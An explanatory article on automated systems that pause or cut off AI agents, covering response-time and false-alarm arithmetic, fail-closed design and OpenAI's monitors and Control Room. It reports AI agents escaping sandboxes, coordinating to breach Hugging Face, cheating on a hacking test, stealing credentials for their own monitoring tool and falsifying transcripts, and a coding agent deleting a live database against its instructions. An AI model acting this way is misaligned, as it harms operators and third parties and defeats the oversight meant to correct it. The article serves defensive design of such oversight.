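# Automated systems that stop AI agents: why they may need to act faster than people, and what authority they could safely hold

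## What an automated overseer is and how a stop works

An automated overseer is a system that watches AI agents and can intervene without waiting for a person's approval, for example by pausing an agent or cutting off its access. Developers are interested in such systems because an agent can do harm before a person has time to read an alert and respond. Giving a machine this authority is risky because it may stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong or fail to stop one that is misbehaving.

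### Agents and the systems that watch them

An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. It usually consists of a language model, external tools and data sources, memory, and a planning workflow, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries. People set the agent's goals and the conditions that trigger it, and it then works without continuous human involvement. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

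The software that connects a model to its tools is called a harness, and it determines which actions the agent can take. An instruction to stop therefore does little while the agent can still use its tools, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out. An overseer that only tells the model to stop depends on the model obeying, so it is less reliable than one that acts on the harness, the accounts or the network.

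An overseer's permissions are the specific actions that the technical set-up and the organisation's rules let it take, such as pausing a job or revoking a credential (a password, key or token that opens a service). Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. The six agencies apply this principle to agents, and it applies equally to whatever supervises them.

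A monitor detects and reports suspicious behaviour, but it may have no power to intervene. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses the term "real-time failure detection" for automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or passes the matter to a person. Only a system that can itself halt the agent is an automated overseer. Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others are AI models that analyse the agent's actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that rules offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure, while a supervising model has the same reliability problems as the agent it supervises.

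A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each of the system's actions, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while they watch and can veto. IT Revolution recommends the first arrangement for high-risk tasks and the second for lower-risk ones. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, adds "off the loop", where no person takes part, and argues that the loop metaphor is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, makes the narrower complaint that people who use these phrases often fail to say which loop they mean.

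An agent's actions form one loop that a person can supervise, and an automated overseer adds a second, made up of the decisions to stop the agent. One company might let an agent send messages without approval but require a person to authorise every shutdown. Another might let the overseer pause the agent at once, with a person on the loop who can reverse the pause. Both companies could truthfully claim human oversight, but the second would respond to an emergency much faster.

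### Response time

Response time runs from a harmful act to the moment a stop takes effect. It has three parts:

response time = detection + decision + enforcement

Detection lasts until an alert appears. Decision lasts until a person or a preset rule settles on a stop, and enforcement lasts until the agent can no longer act. If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the damage follows from a simple multiplication:

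harm before the stop = rate of harm × response time

An agent that performs one harmful action per second would perform 30 in half a minute and 1,800 in half an hour.

The sum also shows why a faster monitor can make almost no difference. Suppose the half hour consists of one minute for detection, 28 minutes for somebody to read the alert and decide, and one minute for enforcement. A monitor that raises the alarm instantly prevents only 60 of the 1,800 actions. If a preset rule makes the decision in one second instead, the total falls to 121 actions, even with the old monitor. Detection and enforcement then account for nearly all the remaining delay, and speeding up the decision further could prevent at most one more action.

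People take time to decide when to intervene, and training only partly fixes this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. This takes time, and acting sooner means acting on weaker evidence. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* argues that many autonomous systems will often act too fast for a person to intervene suitably, and that network delays add to the problem when the person is remote.

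People may also not be watching. Software developers who took part in the study *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely observed their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect the developers didn't watch because they handed out small, quick tasks and could check the results afterwards. The finding therefore doesn't show how trained staff with a duty to respond would behave. However, they may have difficulties too, because according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseeing a capable system degrades the capacities that oversight requires. A slow human check can also obscure responsibility. The legal scholar Fink, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that he or she could not realistically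 have prevented.

Automating the decision to stop an agent does not help if the mechanism that carries out the stop fails. In a September 2026 case that Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

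### Where the harm-rate model fails

The multiplication is accurate only if the rate of harmful actions is steady. If agents can start other agents, the rate can grow, and a delay can allow more harm than the simple model predicts. Suppose one agent takes one harmful action a second, and the number of such agents doubles every five minutes. After half an hour they will have taken 18,900 harmful actions, instead of the 1,800 a single agent would have taken. After half a minute the total is 30 in both cases, because the first doubling hasn't happened yet.

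The model fails more seriously when a single act does all the damage. An agent can delete the only copy of a database in a second, so stopping it after three seconds is as useless as stopping it after thirty. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions. It treats reversibility as one of three factors that determine how much real-time detection an agent needs, along with the stakes of its actions and what its design enables it to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which approaches the problem from the legal side, warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents, especially when their actions are consequential and irreversible.

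For such actions, the check has to come before the act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. These checks delay every action they cover, even when nothing is wrong, whereas a stop after the fact delays only the agents it stops.

Harm can also continue after the agent has stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a hypothetical agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so someone must find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to block. In the model, response time then ends only when the last connected system stops acting on what the agent sent it.

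A fixed cap limits damage even if nothing detects a problem. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested caps on the number of steps and on spending, along with pauses for human approval and a breaker for agents stuck in repeating loops. A 100-dollar cap keeps an agent's direct spending within that sum, however long anyone takes to notice a problem. But a cap limits only the quantity it counts, so an agent well within its budget can still delete the database.

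### Ways to intervene

The press uses "kill switch" for almost any emergency stop. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* defines it as a mechanism that shuts an agent down before it can do more damage. Overseers can use several distinct interventions, with different costs when the alarm turns out to be false:

- Hold an action: one request waits, unexecuted, until a person or a rule clears it.
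- Pause: the agent stops but keeps its state, meaning its memory and its place in the task, so that work can resume.
- Revoke access: the agent may keep running, but its credentials no longer open some or all services.
- Isolate: the overseer cuts the agent off from networks, tools or other agents, which security staff also call quarantine.
- Roll back: the system restores files, settings or records to an earlier safe state.
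- Terminate: the process ends and may lose its state.
- Delete: the agent and its stored data disappear for good.

Holding one action need not stop the rest of an agent's work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes software that traces which planned steps depend on the held action and lets the others proceed. For example, an agent waiting for approval of a payment could keep sorting invoices. This addresses the concern that organisations will narrow the scope of oversight if every check blocks the whole chain of steps. However, the software needs an accurate map of the dependencies, because a step wrongly treated as independent could still cause the harm that the hold was meant to prevent.

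A pause preserves the most options, but it reaches only the processes that the overseer controls. Gulf News reports that, under August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. Revoking access blocks an agent at the services it tries to use. This is much easier when each agent has its own identity, because revoking a credential shared by ten agents stops all ten. IT Brew reports that Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent a separate identity.

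The scope of a stop matters as much as its type. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has developed a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A false alarm delays one request if the stop covers only that request, but loses a day's business if it covers the whole account.

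Rolling back repairs damage, while the other measures only prevent more of it. However, a rollback can restore only what was saved, and it cannot recall an email. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, an Australian government standard from the Digital Transformation Agency, combines kill switches with rollback and secure decommissioning, and warns that an agent not decommissioned in time may leave working access behind. Termination and deletion end an agent's activity more firmly than a pause, but they can destroy unfinished work and evidence that investigators need.

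### Fail closed and fail open

The overseer is itself software and can break. Its monitor may crash, or it may lose its connection to the agents. When this happens, a system that fails closed blocks activity by default, while one that fails open lets activity continue.

In a common fail-closed design, the agent's permission to act expires unless the overseer renews it. For example, the harness might require a fresh signal every five seconds and refuse all actions without one. If the overseer crashes, an agent that takes one action a second can perform about five unsupervised actions before the harness blocks it. In a fail-open design, the harness allows actions unless it receives a stop order, so it can't distinguish an overseer that has crashed from one that has found no problem.

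Hemingway recommends fail-closed controls that work across an organisation's whole fleet of agents. The six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, similarly advise operators to make agents stop and refer the issue to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios. They also recommend graceful degradation, meaning that an agent keeps some functions when others fail. Stopping and graceful degradation conflict unless somebody decides in advance which functions are safe to keep.

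If an overseer fails closed, a fault in it stops every agent that depends on it. This is a nuisance for agents that draft reports, but suddenly stopping an agent that adjusts the cooling in a building full of servers could cause damage. Failing open avoids such outages but leaves the agents unsupervised during faults that an attacker might try to cause. Neither option can be called safe until it is clear what happens when the agent does nothing.

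### False alarms

A false alarm is an alert about behaviour that was acceptable. If it triggers an intervention, the result is a wrongful stop. False alarms are hard to avoid even with a very accurate monitor, because it examines far more acceptable actions than harmful ones.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

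| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All actions | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are true, which is just under 0.9%. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and *f* the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly flags, then:

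share of alarms that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) calls *f* the false-positive rate or false-alarm rate. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Here *f* is 0.1%, but over 99% of alarms are false. Overlooking how rare the harmful cases are is called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still lacks a clear understanding of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

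Catching all 10 harmful actions would barely help, because only 10 of the 1,010 alarms, about 1%, would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 9 acceptable actions in a million, roughly a hundredth of the original rate.

A system that stops on every alarm would intervene about once every 86 seconds. All but nine of the day's stops would be wrongful, and one harmful action would still get through. If a person needed ten minutes to review each stop, the reviews would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between false alarms, which erode users' trust and reduce the agents' autonomy, and missed detections, which let harm proceed.

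The harm from a wrongful stop depends on how much the overseer stops. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable actions and holds only the actions it flags, the other 99.9% pass without delay. If it terminates the whole job at the first alarm, an innocent job of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of being stopped, assuming the errors are independent. At one action a second, that job would take under 17 minutes. A monitor that is accurate enough to hold single actions can therefore be useless for deciding when to terminate a job.

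The base rate also changes with circumstances. Among agents that have already tried to reach a forbidden network, perhaps one action in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 100,000. With the same monitor, about 47% of alarms would then be true. An overseer can therefore watch agents more closely if they have already acted suspiciously.

Another remedy is to stop an agent only when a second monitor agrees. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend multiple independent monitoring systems. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked each of the 1,009 flagged actions, about eight true alarms and one false alarm would remain each day, so nearly nine in ten stops would be justified. But the second check slows the response and lets one more harmful action through on most days. It also brings no gain if both monitors make the same mistakes, as two copies of one AI model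 might.

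## How fast agents have caused harm: two incidents of 2026

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted a small company's live database, reportedly in nine seconds. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had first seen agents using the internet without permission more than six weeks earlier. Nobody could have stopped the deletion within nine seconds, but people had many chances to stop OpenAI's agents.

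### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In May, OpenAI gave some agents training tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach. One agent left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. In July, agents did the same during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran this test in sandboxes (closed environments without direct internet access) and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

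Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the date Hugging Face cut the agents off. They work at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
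| May 12, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the package service; an internal team notices at about this time |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5, 19:50 | After an outage, responders open a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
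| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| Less than 13 hours later | Agents have administrator-level access across several Hugging Face clusters (groups of linked machines) |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

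OpenAI's staff had most of the important facts well before July 11, but the facts were spread among different people. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May, though more precisely, one team knew. In June, responders traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the network, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. When the package service broke down in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

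In its July 5 response, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions. But it resumed the evaluations two days later, and agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

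About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. An overseer that stopped only the first attacker would have left hundreds of other agents with the same information.

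Something close to a mass stop then happened by accident. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents' runs ended together, including those of every central coordinator the researchers had identified. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, although they attribute this partly to the agents finding nothing useful for cheating on the test. Ending so many runs slowed the attack but did not stop it, and the remaining agents downloaded private source code on July 13.

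OpenAI began stopping its agents' runs about 193 hours after their first command on a Hugging Face server. Detection took 188 of those hours, and decision and enforcement took the other five and a half. Stopping the runs at the alert would have cut the total by about 3%, but it would not have spared Hugging Face any harm, because Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days earlier. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

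A faster stop would, however, have protected OpenAI. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert. The agents reached them 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so an overseer with authority to cut off the affected accounts could have prevented this theft. It would have had to act on the accounts rather than the ExploitGym runs, because staff did not connect the alert to those runs until later.

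### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* what happened when a coding agent ran into a credential error during routine work. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing.

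The agent tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database and its backups, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user requested them, but nothing in the software enforced that rule.

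Crane reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the deletion request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* but doesn't say how long it took. The exact time matters little because that one request did all the damage.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab.

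Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. That safeguard would have helped, but it did not apply when a program sent the same request directly. After another customer's volume disappeared on April 13, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent.

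### The argument from speed

The argument for letting a machine stop agents without waiting for a person has four premises:

1. Agents act faster than people respond.
2. The harm they can do in that time is serious or irreversible.
3. Attempts to prevent the harm will sometimes fail.
4. A machine can recognise the harm in time to stop it.

The PocketOS agent acted faster than any person could have responded. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence that agents act too fast for people to stop. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) repeats Hugging Face's finding of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on July 11, the busiest day, an average of one every 11 seconds. At that rate, a half-hour response time would have allowed about 160 actions. Most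 of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

Thirteen hours is long enough for a security team on duty to intervene. But July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that the company's staffing and alert rules contributed to the delay, along with the agents' speed.

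Speed also creates work for defenders. Hugging Face, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that agents can test more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence to interpret. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. People may therefore need automation to understand an attack even when they have time to decide whether to stop the agent.

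Both incidents caused serious harm, but much of it was reversible. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, although the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday could not be undone. At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could replace the credentials and rebuild its machines, but it could not undo the exposure of its code. The agents seem to have destroyed little. Fortune reports that every destructive command they sent to cloud services was only a simulation. Stopping the agents during those 13 hours could have limited what they copied later, but it would not have recovered what they had already taken.

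Prevention failed at both companies, but OpenAI's failure supports the premise better. Its agents escaped from closed environments through vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, and even a careful operator cannot fix a vulnerability it doesn't know exists. The PocketOS incident shows only that a known precaution was missing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that even the Hugging Face attack calls for familiar remedies, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials, because only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Those measures would have made the attack harder but would not have removed the unknown vulnerabilities.

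The hardest question is whether a machine can recognise the harm in time. OpenAI's security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the first command ran at Hugging Face, but staff investigated and judged that the run could continue. If an automated overseer had paused the run, the same staff would have reviewed the pause and might well have lifted it. The restart on July 7 supports this, because OpenAI had interrupted the agents' activity without understanding it well enough to stop them from resuming it.

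An automatic pause could still have helped if the rules had required a good explanation before a restart. Under its later monitoring rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the burden of proof was the other way round, which let the run continue. But the later rule's effectiveness depends on which explanations staff accept, and in June they already had one: the agents were taking a hacking test. Such a test may require actions that look like attacks.

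OpenAI believes that its current monitors, which read the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for. The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, though OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

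The harm at PocketOS would have been hard to recognise for a different reason. Railway received a valid token and a valid command, as it would from a legitimate deployment script. Only a block before the act could have helped. A rule that held every deletion of a live database would have caught this one without having to recognise harm or judge the agent's intentions.

The four premises also leave out the harm done by wrongful stops. Pausing a test run wastes some computing time, so OpenAI could have tolerated many false alarms in June. Cutting a business off from its own database would do more harm. Michael Vallas, whose company sells hardware for isolating systems, recommends automatic physical disconnection because human review takes too long. He concedes that a company should not cut off its most vital system unless the attack would do more damage than the outage. His proposal would not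 have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which finished before any alert.

During the emergency, automated safeguards wrongly stopped part of Hugging Face's own investigation. Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines.

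### Slowing the agents instead

If agents are too fast for people, their operators could slow them down and keep people in charge of stopping them. This would avoid giving a machine authority over other machines. Operators could limit how often agents act, delay their irreversible actions or reduce what they can access.

Rate limits would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent needed only one request. They would also have been hard to set at OpenAI. A limit of one action a minute for each agent would have allowed 700 attackers 700 actions a minute, far more than the five or so a minute that Hugging Face reconstructed for July 11. The limit would have had to cover the whole group. A group limit of one action a minute might have stretched the 13 hours to nearly three days, assuming that progress depended only on the number of actions. But 1,200 agents sharing that limit would each act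 once every 20 hours, too slow to be useful for ordinary work.

Limiting only the requests that leave the sandbox would have fewer drawbacks than slowing agents down in general. But if agents should have no internet access, those requests need to be blocked, and OpenAI believed it was already blocking them. Slowing the agents down would also have given staff more time, but it would not have helped them understand what the June alert meant.

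Delays work much better against deletion. Railway (2026) now keeps volumes for 48 hours after a program requests their deletion, as it already did for requests made through its website. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with that delay he could have undone it, and PocketOS would not have needed an automated overseer. Abdelwahab describes the general approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

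The delay is a drawback for deployment scripts, which had relied on Railway to carry out each request at once, and for customers who need data deleted the same day and must now wait two days. The agent must also be unable to waive the delay. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval through a separate channel. This would require somebody to be available to approve legitimate deletions.

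A grace period does not help with copying, because once an agent has sent a private file elsewhere, no one can undo the disclosure. OpenAI could have held every outgoing transfer until a person had checked it, but agents that need software packages or web pages would have spent much of their time waiting. The case for an automated overseer is stronger here, because it could let ordinary transfers through and cut off an agent when a suspicious pattern appeared.

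Narrower access would have prevented the PocketOS deletion with the least effort. Abdelwahab points out that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but that its interface made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Crane complained that he could not restrict a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Either restriction could have protected the live database. The work mostly involves choosing permissions and correcting them when an agent legitimately needs more.

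Narrower access would have disrupted more work at OpenAI, where some agents needed packages or web pages. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness according to the threats it knew about. After the incident, it removed the package service from the research environment and initially blocked all outgoing connections.

Tight restrictions can also provoke the behaviour they are supposed to prevent. The agents in the May training runs began searching for other routes because the restrictions blocked files that their tasks required. In ExploitGym, no model had ever solved 22% of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An operator who narrows an agent's access therefore has to check that the agent can still do its task, or give it an acceptable way to report that it can't.

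## OpenAI's monitors and Control Room

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its own agents. On November 9, 2026, it announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to AI models within 35 seconds. Better monitoring reduces the time it takes to detect a problem, and Control Room reduces the time it takes to stop a job once that decision is made. OpenAI has given the decision partly to staff and partly to the monitors.

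### How an alarm reaches a person

Before the attack, OpenAI's monitoring focused on the models its staff used internally and on training runs for its most advanced models. Some other runs in which models used tools had no such monitoring. OpenAI replaced this with a broader system in August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

An alarm now begins with activation classifiers, detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. They run at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, so they can react while an agent is still working out what to do. When they flag something, the system passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case escalates. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. They look for unauthorised access,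 data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces the activity. If an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

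SecurityWeek describes the pause as required, but OpenAI says only that it is "expected." Either way, a person has to pause the run, so it continues if nobody answers the page. A timer could prevent this by pausing the run after 30 minutes unless somebody had cleared the alert. The teams would have as much time to investigate as they do now.

If the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep working for an hour. At one harmful action per second, that allows 3,600 actions. A one-hour response would still have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, but not the deletion at PocketOS. The hour starts only when the system surfaces the activity, so if a theft looks like ordinary work until its last step, most of the harm may happen before then.

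Using cheap detectors before expensive ones keeps the cost of monitoring down:

added cost = cost of the classifiers + share of activity escalated × cost of investigating it

Suppose the classifiers add 1% to the cost of running an agent, and investigating a stretch of activity costs half as much as the activity itself. Investigating everything would add 51% in total, while investigating only the tenth that the classifiers escalate would add 6%. But the investigators would never see harmful activity that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers escalate 95% of harmful activity and the investigators recognise 95% of what they receive, the whole system catches about 90%.

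OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors (running a model to produce output), though the figure varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference compute, for example, monitoring would add 10% to the total compute it uses for inference.

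The August rules require this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a newer model, might have critical cyber capabilities under the company's risk framework, and it now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

### A monitor that pauses first

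OpenAI had already built a monitor that pauses the agent before, rather than after, a person reviews the case. During limited internal use, a model trained for very long tasks had taken actions that its users had not authorised and that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added the monitor before restoring access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

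This monitor reviews the whole session instead of judging each action separately. An agent might open a customer list, copy it into a new file and send the file to an outside address. Each step could be routine, but together they would leak the list. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

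The session monitor is therefore an automated overseer, though its only known power is to pause one session at a time. It stops a misbehaving agent sooner than the August procedure would, but its false alarms delay work longer. If a false alarm pauses a session at one in the morning and the user doesn't check it until nine, the agent sits idle for eight hours. Under the August procedure, it would have kept working while staff investigated.

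The two arrangements also differ in who can let the agent continue. A user knows what the agent was meant to do and can often tell quickly whether it went too far. But the user wants the task finished and may not know about related alerts elsewhere in the company. The August procedure brings in the safety and security teams, who can more easily recognise an attack spread across many sessions. User review is more suitable when an agent has exceeded one person's instructions than when it may be attacking another company.

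To test the session monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier system had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no detection rate. The model may not have misbehaved in the same way on each replay, which makes the comparison less exact. OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar ones.

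OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks after it restored access. This is encouraging, but the company could count only the circumventions it noticed. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often. It says this has not weakened them, but without figures for both false alarms and missed harm, outsiders cannot tell whether reducing one has increased the other.

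### When the automatic stop failed

By September, OpenAI also expected at least some training runs to stop automatically. That month, an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

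In the run whose automatic stop failed, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Staff then took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand. A working automatic stop could have cut the whole response from about two and three-quarter hours to roughly 15 minutes.

The failure also seems to have slowed the staff down. OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, said it led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have expected the system to stop severe cases automatically, and so taken the continuing run as a sign that the problem was not serious. If so, the automation made staff slower to step in when it failed.

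If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule should have led to a pause about two hours earlier. A clearer display could help by showing whether the monitor had ordered a stop and whether the order had taken effect. Staff would then know whether the monitor had failed to stop a run or had not tried to.

Ending the run did not close the gap in the sandbox, which other runs might also have been able to use. OpenAI therefore paused training with tools for its most capable models, as Doan reports, and decided not to resume training the model involved. Training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. An overseer that can stop only the run it has flagged would not have protected the other runs. Stopping all runs protects against a shared flaw but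 also interrupts much legitimate work.

### How Control Room stops a job

Control Room keeps a register of research jobs and decides whether each may continue to get output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how the parts fit together:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task, and its code obtains a unique identifier from Control Room.
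2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that identifier to an inference engine, the software and hardware that run the model.
3. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorises the job.
4. If a monitor detects a serious problem, it can send Control Room an order to stop the job.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its further requests.

Researchers can give the order too. Every job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe.

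The identifier matters because one job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. Diario TI reports that a stop order applies to the job across all its engines and models. Other jobs on those engines can continue. After the July attack, by contrast, OpenAI paused frontier inference in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume.

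An order stops every agent in a job, so its reach depends on how researchers have divided the work into jobs. One order stops 700 misbehaving agents if they all belong to the same job, but if they are spread across 70 jobs, Control Room needs 70 orders and the monitor has to identify every job. In a large job, however, a false alarm about one agent interrupts all the others that share its job identifier.

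OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because it could not rely on each job's code. Researchers and teams write that code and change it often, so a stop mechanism inside it might be missing, outdated or broken. The inference software has far fewer versions, and OpenAI controls them more centrally. A job with faulty code, or an agent that ignores an instruction to stop, still gets no further output once the engine refuses its requests.

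This works only if every engine performs the check. OpenAI uses AI agents and ordinary programs to search continuously for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the connection disabled, by accident or on purpose. An engine without the check can produce output until a search finds it.

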